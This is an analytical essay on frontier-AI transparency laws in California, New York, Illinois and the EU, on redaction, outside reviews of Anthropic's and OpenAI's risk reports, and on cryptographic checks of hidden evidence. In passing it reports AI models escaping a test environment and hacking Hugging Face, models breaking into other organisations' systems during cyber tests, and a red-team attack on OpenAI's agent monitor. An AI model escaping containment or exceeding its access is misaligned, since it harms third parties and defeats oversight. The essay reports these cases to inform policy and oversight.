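The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Its main duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

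A large developer must publish a framework describing how it sets capability thresholds, tests for them, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights. It must review the framework every year and publish any important change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

The developer must also publish a report on each new model by the time of release. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else the developer did to follow its framework. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

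SB 53 requires only summaries, so a developer can leave out a lot without redacting anything. The developer has to explain its redactions, but not what it never included. A summary doesn't have to include a score, a human comparison or an account of elicitation. A developer could write only that its tests found no unacceptable biological risk. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, but an accurate summary can still give too little detail for readers to check.

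### Redactions under SB 53

A developer may redact information when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. These grounds cover most of the legitimate reasons for withholding details of an evaluation. A laboratory protocol would fall under public safety, and an unfixed flaw in a filter under cybersecurity or public safety. The grounds do not include avoiding embarrassment or keeping test questions out of future training data. To withhold test questions for the latter reason, a developer would have to call them a trade secret or a hazard.

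The developer must describe "the character and justification" of each redaction in the published version. For example, it might say that it removed two sentences on laboratory technique to protect public safety. Readers would then at least know that something is missing and the reason the company gives for withholding it.

Developers have to explain a redaction only as far as the reasons for it allow, so the more dangerous a passage is, the less they may have to explain. That is unavoidable when the explanation is public. EPA avoids the problem by having chemical companies send it their full reasons in confidence, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to give officials a fuller explanation.

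Californian officials don't routinely see the redacted text either, though they do receive confidential reports about other things. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public can't obtain these reports through a records request.

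A large developer that breaks the law faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. An unnecessary redaction would presumably count as a violation, because the published document would not comply with the law. Smaller developers of such models may also redact their reports, but the fines don't apply to them.

The Attorney General could probably demand the original text in an investigation, but would first need some reason to suspect the redaction, which an employee might supply. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the Attorney General that their company has broken the law, if they have reasonable cause to believe it. For example, a biologist who saw a manager redact an embarrassing score and cite public safety as the reason could report it.

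The developer has to keep the unredacted information for only five years, but the redaction never expires. The developer could lawfully delete the original in the sixth year, after which nobody could check whether the redaction was justified.

### New York and Illinois

The redaction clauses in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* are almost identical in wording to California's. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

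Lawyers disagree about how similar the three laws are overall. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as "substantially harmonized" and, in effect, a national standard. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an emerging patchwork. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, describes all three in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The statutes support this description, and their grounds for redaction are uniform. They differ much more in who can examine what a developer has redacted.

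New York gave up some oversight of AI developers during negotiations over its RAISE Act. An earlier version let the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division ask for a developer's unredacted safety plan (Hattingh, 2025, *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*). The amended act contains no such right. It also lacks the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

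In other ways New York is stricter than California. Fines can reach $3 million for violations after the first, and developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme. It may write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, and the act gives the example of requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The office might be able to use this power to ask for unredacted reports, or for fuller reasons for redactions in confidence, without a new law. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power under SB 53.

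Illinois has the same maximum fines as New York and is the first state to require independent audits. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year and show it the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid notes and copies, much as in EPA's reading rooms. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its publication duties, including the limits on redaction, so it could find that the developer redacted more than necessary.

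But the auditor can't make the developer restore the passage. The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days but may redact it on the same grounds. In principle, it could redact the auditor's criticism of its redactions if that criticism described the hazard too closely. State officials are entitled only to the redacted report, yet the act exempts any unredacted audit report they possess from records requests, which suggests that its drafters expected officials to obtain one occasionally.

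A yearly audit might also reach a redaction too late, many months after a model's release, when the developer has already replaced the model. The developer chooses the auditor, although neither can have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the findings. Hattingh doubts that auditors with such a broad task would have the interest or expertise to settle disputed trade secret claims. California's SB 813, a bill analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would instead have a state agency designate auditors with demonstrated expertise.

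### The European code

European rules give the regulator much more information than the American laws do, but can give the public less. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The chapter is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign the Code.

A developer that signs must give the European AI Office, which oversees these models for the European Commission, a full report by the time it puts a model on the European market. In some cases it can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. It may redact the AI Office's copy only if national security law requires it. In the report, the developer explains why it considers the risk acceptable and includes at least five samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, chosen at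 random so that it can't pick only reassuring ones.

The Code requires a developer to publish at most a summary, and only if and to the extent that this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, the Code's equivalent of catastrophic risks. The developer may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike the American laws, the Code doesn't require the developer to mark what it removed or explain why, so readers can't tell whether a summary is complete or heavily cut.

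The AI Office could compare the two versions, but the Code doesn't require it to and has no procedure for ordering a fuller summary. Since developers usually sell the same model in Europe and America, the AI Office may hold the original text of a redacted passage that no Californian official has read, but the AI Act's confidentiality rules limit what it can share.

### The rules compared with TSCA

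| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code | TSCA since 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same as California | Same as California | Effectiveness of safeguards, sensitive commercial information | Harm to competitive position |
| Reasons required | Public description and justification | Same as California | Same as California | None | Written reasons to EPA for most claims |
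| Who sees the full text | Nobody outside the company, routinely | Nobody outside the company, routinely | Yearly auditor | AI Office | EPA |
| Who reviews redactions | Nobody, routinely | Nobody, routinely | Auditor, as part of a wider audit | Nobody, routinely | EPA, for names of chemicals on sale and at least a quarter of most other claims |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $37,500 per violation |
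| Expiry of redactions | None | None | None | None | Usually ten years, renewable |

California, New York and the EU Code therefore have no routine review of redactions unless a company arranges one voluntarily. Illinois will have a limited one from 2028. TSCA has the smallest penalty in the table, but it is the only one under which an official regularly reads the full text and can reject a claim.

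The larger American fines don't make up for the missing reviews. If a false redaction has a 1% chance of discovery, then by the formula used earlier for chemical companies, a $1 million fine deters only companies that would gain less than about $10,000 from the redaction. New York's $3 million fine for repeat violations raises that threshold to only about $30,000. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in nearly $1.4 million a day, so it could easily gain more than $30,000 by hiding a result that would delay a release. Bad publicity may deter a company more than the fine does, but it also depends on someone discovering the false redaction.

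The European AI Act's fines apply to breaches of the Act, and a poor summary under a voluntary code isn't necessarily a breach. If a fine does apply, it could reach 3% of turnover, which is $600 million for a company with $20 billion in turnover.

None of the three states has to count redactions or publish how many were unjustified. California's first annual reports, due by January 2027, will cover safety incidents and employees' complaints. Nobody will be able to calculate how often AI redactions are unjustified, as has been done for chemical companies' claims, unless a state decides to collect the figures.

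### A missing assessment

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The dispute is about information OpenAI never published, not redactions. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its required framework in May, in which it promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. But the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September did not include these tiers.

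OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under a separate policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the May document explains how those practices align with specific legal requirements.

This answer is reasonable for cybersecurity, since OpenAI publicly gave Astra its highest rating there, but weak for loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess that risk, so readers had no rating for it under either policy. The Attorney General and a court would have to decide whether the omission broke the law, because SB 53 gives private groups no right to sue. If a court found three violations, the fines would total at most $3 million.

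The Midas Project could make its case because the promise was public and anyone could see that the ratings were missing. If OpenAI had published the four ratings but redacted the evidence for them, the group could not have told whether the ratings were honest.

The complaint could also discourage companies from making specific commitments. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told *Fortune* that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are." SB 53 punishes a developer for breaking its own framework but sets no minimum for how specific the framework has to be. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to promise fewer ratings next year.

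### Calls to amend SB 53

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. California said it didn't meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's first AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

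A serious break-in can go unreported because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. A model can steal another company's data without fitting any of the definition's four categories. Three require an injury, a death or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

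On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to do so. The company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. Such incidents would include conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

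These changes would fill a gap, because a developer must publish a report on a model only when it releases the model. But the changes would require companies to report more without giving anyone the power to check a redaction. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks California should have adopted his stricter 2024 bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

Researchers have also asked California to improve how it verifies companies' statements. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a system in which the state trusts companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, but government bodies have the power to verify it. The report recommends that California strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for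 AI that fully automates AI research. One co-author has since moved to California's Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic, both of which have a direct interest in the law.

SB 53 provides only weak means of verifying developers' redactions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) reports that the expert group whose work led to SB 53 had called third-party risk assessments essential. The law only requires developers to describe how far outside evaluators took part, and a developer can truthfully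 answer that none did.

### The case for light rules

Supporters of light rules argue that legislators don't yet know enough to write detailed ones. The American Enterprise Institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to stay current. Ziosi et al. describe a dilemma in which acting too early can lock in ineffective policies and acting too late leaves people exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better laws later.

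Light rules are also easier to pass. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans before training, the ability to shut a model down, third-party audits and a new state agency, and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called a "very light-touch approach", is in force and has already let outsiders compare OpenAI's promises with its reports.

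Keeping the unredacted text inside the company may also be safer. If every state demanded a copy of each hazardous passage, thieves would have more places to steal it from, and a state emergency office may lack the secure rooms and biologists needed to handle it. Officials could instead send a specialist to read the passage at the company, as Illinois already allows auditors to do. One specialist could do this for several states.

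If SB 53 exists to collect evidence for future laws, that is also a reason to review some redactions, because legislators need to know whether companies are leaving out bad news. Checking a random sample would show whether they are, without imposing rules on how anyone builds or tests a model.

### Letting the state contest a redaction

Hattingh makes the most detailed case for changing the redaction clauses. The article appeared before the three laws were final, but none of them fixed the two problems it identifies.

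First, even a valid trade secret can hide information the public needs. Almost any information can qualify if the company keeps it secret and would lose a commercial advantage by revealing it. Suppose a developer invents an efficient safety test that competitors could copy as soon as they knew the basic idea. The developer might be able to lawfully redact the whole method, and readers couldn't judge the result. Hattingh proposes barring companies from withholding information as a trade secret if the public needs it to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the company manages them.

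The second problem is that nobody can challenge a doubtful claim. Hattingh suggests that developers send their redactions and reasons to the Attorney General, who could contest them after letting the developer respond and propose another way to inform the public. The developer would then publish a revised version.

Both changes would work well for trade secrets, but the exception would not apply to redactions for public safety or national security. A developer that could no longer hide an awkward method as a trade secret might call it a hazard instead. The review therefore has to cover every ground for redaction, and the Attorney General would need scientific advisers to assess hazard claims. The developer should be able to replace a dangerous passage with a general description, even if it loses the argument about the exact wording.

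Hattingh also warns that states may find it harder to tighten these clauses later. The Monsanto case showed that a company can argue that forced disclosure takes its property if the government had led it to expect secrecy. In 2002 a federal appeals court went further and struck down a state law that would have let officials publish the ingredients of tobacco products. Nobody had explicitly promised the tobacco companies secrecy, but the court found that they could reasonably expect it because American law had traditionally allowed it.

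AI developers could make a similar argument after several years of unrestricted trade secret redactions. New York has some protection because its law already gives developers notice that the new office may consider further publication requirements. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they operate there. A court might treat this as registration that a state can grant in return for disclosure, although neither law describes it that way. California has neither protection, so it has the most to gain from adding an exception before companies rely on the current clause.

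## Checking evidence that stays secret

Officials in California and New York don't routinely read what AI developers black out, so developers arrange most checks on secret evidence themselves. A developer can show the hidden material to outside reviewers and let them report on it. Reviewers can judge whether an argument is convincing, but readers have to trust them. A developer can also use cryptography to let readers verify certain facts about a document themselves without reading it, but this answers only narrow questions.

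### Attestations

An attestation is a signed public statement by an outside reviewer who has seen the withheld material. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, asks for one when a developer leaves hazardous details out of a model report.

An attestation that a reviewer has read the missing test questions proves little more than that the questions exist. Readers learn much more if the reviewer also confirms that the public description of the questions is accurate and says whether the hidden material supports the company's conclusion. A reviewer can usually do both without revealing any biological details.

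### Anthropic's rules for redaction and review

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on July 8, 2026, sets rules for redacting the company's risk reports. The permitted reasons for redaction include complying with laws and contracts and protecting intellectual property, public safety or privacy. The company promises to disclose every redaction in the public version and aims to give a brief reason for each. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report and can object if they think the public version hides too much.

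Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that the pace of AI progress has doubled and automated research plausibly explains much of the increase. A report is significantly redacted if someone who read only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. The chief executive, the executive responsible for the policy, the board, or the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust (whose trustees elect most of the board) can decide that a report is significantly redacted.

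Neither condition includes biological weapons, so the policy wouldn't require a review even if a model could give real help with such a weapon and Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence. The trust can choose to ask for a review.

In a full review, the reviewers see the whole report except anything that the law forbids Anthropic to share or that would endanger its legal right to confidentiality if shared. Anthropic can split the sections among several reviewers. They receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. These rules don't require the review to finish before a model's release.

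The reviewers assess the report's evidence and reasoning. They also assess the scope of its redactions, the stated reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any redaction is material to the reviewers' disagreements with the company. The last assessment is especially useful because it helps readers distinguish redactions that protect the business from those that hide a dispute about safety. Reviewers may not disclose confidential information such as a model's architecture, size or cost, but they may publish anything else, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

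Anthropic picks the reviewers. They need experience with tests for dangerous abilities, and they can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff. They also shouldn't depend entirely on AI developers for their income and reputation. The trust gained the power to request reviews and approve the choice of reviewers in April 2026, according to the policy's list of changes (Anthropic, 2026).

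### What METR said about the redactions

METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports from October 2025 to November 2026. They cover sabotage by AI models, misalignment (a model having goals its developer didn't intend) and the automation of AI research. None covers biological weapons, so they provide little evidence about redactions meant to keep hazardous science from attackers.

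Early reviews were favourable. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted versions of its report. The redacted passages were short and concerned training methods, the filtering of training data, differences between models and the status of internal research. METR agreed that they were commercially sensitive or could help someone misuse a model. The only redacted details that affected METR's conclusions were about how much Anthropic's models had changed between generations. At METR's suggestion, the public report described the kind of information Anthropic had shared about those changes.

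The review also improved the report. An earlier draft of METR's review raised 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version raised 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, and Anthropic had addressed many of the others by then.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined five redactions in a report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and that the public-safety label should also have mentioned the company's own security. It thought Anthropic could safely have published part of one passage, but judged that publishing all five would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk.

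But much of what METR learned wasn't in the report. Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions, disclosing, for instance, that an automated check of the tasks used in training had failed on 4% of them, and that an experiment on the model's ability to carry out hidden side tasks had methodological problems. Learning of the experiment's problems slightly reduced METR's worry about the model, since the true score was probably lower than the published one, but made METR suspect that other experiments had undetected problems. METR didn't review whether Anthropic should have included such information.

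A company could therefore get its redactions approved by leaving awkward evidence out of the draft. The same gap appears in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). That section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had no specific redactions but relied on non-public evidence, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. METR's original review (2026) had found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. An attestation should cover important omissions as well as visible redactions.

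### The assessment of November 2026

The hardest case so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

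Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was slowing research down. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to say that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

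Readers can still see how much the public evidence shows. Using a combined index of benchmark scores, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that this interval reflects uncertainty about each model's score but not METR's choice of method. With other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The public figures are compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling of the pace, and readers depend on METR's reading of the hidden evidence to narrow the range. METR was not unanimous, and it wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

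The reviewers did find a difference between the public and private versions that outsiders could not have seen. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the company's overall speedup could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement may have been accurate, but it sounded more certain than the private version.

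METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Whether the pace of progress has doubled is also part of the test for whether Anthropic's policy requires an outside review, and Anthropic makes that close judgment itself.

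Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This argument serves Anthropic's interests, but it may still be true. If the details would speed up AI development elsewhere, publishing them could add to the risk that METR was measuring.

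The argument is much weaker as a reason for withholding the evidence from a government or legislature. Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment, and the company declined. In a letter of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), he asked again for a confidential copy, by December 11. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but pointed out that the company could still show it to a committee in confidence. Anthropic could reasonably ask how the committee would store the document and who would read it.

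### Reviews at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

METR has worked with OpenAI on narrower questions. After METR published an evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, a METR staff member, listed what the public version left out: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. In October 2026, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR had not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

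Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Any company could leave before approving the use of its non-public information, and METR would not reveal that the company had left. Companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that the pilot was not designed to hold companies firmly to account. METR's list contains no review of a Google DeepMind risk report, though it doesn't include everything METR publishes.

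The terms of these reviews vary a great deal, even with one company. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic could edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

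| Work by METR | What it had to go on | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, early 2026, METR | Non-public information from the companies | Redact its own information, or leave the pilot silently |
| Mythos 5.1 summary, September 2026, METR | Ten business days with the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview | Edit it, with METR's approval of the final version |
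| Misalignment review, October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues | The internal risk report only | Redact it or veto publication |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026, METR | Eleven weeks of interviews and internal data | Redact non-public information, but METR could say so |

The October veto does not match the freedom to publish that Anthropic promises for full reviews under its policy. METR had agreed to the October review before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and METR expected different terms in future. Readers should therefore check each review's terms rather than assume the company's general policy applied.

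### Payment, time and selection

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although it received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. Other developers have also given METR access and free usage. It had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months before August 2026, so it can survive without developers' fees, but it still needs their cooperation. Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An unpaid reviewer may fear losing the access that makes its work worth funding, just as an auditor paid by the developer, as in Illinois, may fear losing its fee.

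Staff can also have conflicts of interest. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR disclosed this too, which is important because a developer can influence a review by choosing what it examines as well as what is redacted.

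More time improves a review but delays it. METR's review of the section on automated research appeared on November 5 but covered models that Anthropic had in mid-July. By the time it appeared, METR had published summaries of its tests on two newer Anthropic models.

Permanent access could shorten that delay, because the reviewers would already know the company's systems when a new model arrived. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace in its offices, company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic can still require some redactions. The arrangement also raises questions about independence, as Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026) notes. Reviewers who share an office with a company's staff learn more about the company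 but may become reluctant to embarrass the people they work with.

The developer's choice of reviewers can mislead readers even if every reviewer is honest. If each of three reviewers has an independent 20% chance of wrongly endorsing a weak report, the chance that at least one endorses it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A developer that can veto publication could then publish only a favourable review, and readers would never hear of the others. The developer can prevent this by announcing each review before it starts and giving up its veto.

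Preparing for an outside review can also uncover problems before the reviewers have read anything. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, and it disclosed three break-ins into other organisations' systems. While collecting transcripts to share with METR in August, it noticed a set that its search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this set contained a fourth break-in. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

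Reviewers are also targets for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public AI models in March and tried to reach internal data through an exposed part of its systems in May. It believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards. Such attacks are another reason to let reviewers read a laboratory protocol only on the developer's premises.

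### Committing to a hidden document

A hash commitment proves that a hidden document hasn't changed, even if nobody outside the company keeps a copy. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, and changing one comma produces a completely different one. With a good 256-bit function, finding two files with the same fingerprint by brute force would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

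To commit to a document *d*, the developer picks a long random number *r* and publishes the fingerprint of the two together:

c = H(r, d)

The developer keeps *r* and *d* secret. When it later reveals them, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result is *c*. It can't substitute a more flattering document, because that would produce a different fingerprint.

The random number matters most for short redactions. Suppose a developer blacks out the name of a virus and publishes the fingerprint of the name alone. An attacker could calculate the fingerprints of twenty likely names and see which one matches. If the developer mixed in a secret random number, the attacker would have to guess that number too.

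If a developer published a separate fingerprint beside each redaction in a model report, it could later reveal one passage without revealing the others. A passage too dangerous to publish could stay secret from the public forever, but a regulator or court could still read it years later and confirm that it is the original text. This would strengthen laws such as California's, under which nobody outside the company may see the text until an investigation begins. The developer would also have to keep *r* safe, since nobody could verify the passage without it.

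Commitments can also protect against changes made after a test. Before testing a model, a developer could commit to the score that counts as crossing its threshold, then reveal that score with the results. A developer that finds a software flaw could publish a fingerprint of the flaw's description immediately and the description itself after the repair. Readers could then confirm that the developer knew about the flaw when it published the fingerprint, and attackers would have learned nothing useful from the fingerprint.

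Publishing a document's fingerprint commits a developer to its contents but doesn't show that they are true. A developer can commit to a false score as easily as to a real one. It can also publish two fingerprints, one for "the model crossed the threshold" and one for "it did not", and later reveal whichever statement suits it. To prevent the second problem, the developer should make only one commitment for each item, label it publicly with its purpose, and be required to open it when a regulator asks.

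### Proving a statement without revealing the evidence

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a precise statement is true without revealing why. In a standard example, Ann tells Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls that look identical to him have different colours. Ben shows her one ball in each hand, hides them behind his back, secretly decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ann then says whether he swapped them, and they repeat the test 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. If she is right every time, Ben is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which.

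Modern versions replace Ben's questions with a calculation, so the prover can publish one file that anyone can check. The statement being proved has to be something a computer can test. For example, a security researcher could prove that they have an input that makes a certain program reveal a password, without showing the input.

An AI developer could combine such a proof with a commitment by publishing a fingerprint of 200 graded answers and proving that their average score is below 40%, without revealing any answer. The proof would rule out a mistake or a lie in the arithmetic. It wouldn't show that the graders were competent, that the questions were relevant or that the answers came from the model named in the report. The developer could in principle prove the last point too, but for a large model this takes far more computing than running the model.

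Most disputes about dangerous-capability evaluations involve matters that no computer can test. For example, a company can't express "our staff tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities" as a mathematical statement. A proof can also be an attention hazard, because attackers who learn that a flaw exists know it is worth looking for.

### Tests on data that outsiders cannot read

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that keeps a program and its data encrypted in memory, so even the computer's owner can't easily read them. The chip can also sign a certificate showing which program it ran. Suppose an outside group has a secret biology test and a developer has a secret model. They agree on a program, load the test and the model into the enclave, and release only the score. The group never gets the model, and the developer never sees the questions, so it can't train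 on or leak them.

Enclaves would also let outsiders analyse hidden results. In the November assessment, METR's estimate depended heavily on its statistical assumptions. Other statisticians could run their own analyses on Anthropic's unpublished benchmark scores inside an enclave and receive only the final estimates. This wouldn't help with evidence from interviews, which nobody can reduce to a calculation.

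The program's output needs limits, because answers that are harmless separately can reveal a secret together. If a statistician asks for the average of 20 secret scores and then for the average of 19 of them, they can calculate the remaining score. The parties could limit the number of questions or add a little random error to the answers. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and attackers have sometimes extracted data from enclaves. For the most dangerous biological material, an isolated computer in a guarded room may be safer.

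An enclave also prevents reviewers from reading the transcripts, which they often need to do. A model might score badly because it refused to answer or because the test software failed, and a reviewer who receives only the score can't tell whether either happened. A better arrangement is to let a few vetted people read a random sample of the transcripts and a larger group run calculations on the rest.

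### The cryptography findings of late 2026

In the week of November 30, 2026, the public learned of two sets of findings about cryptography but could check only one. Anthropic published four papers presenting an internal Claude model's results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The Record reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that the proofs are machine-checked in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify.

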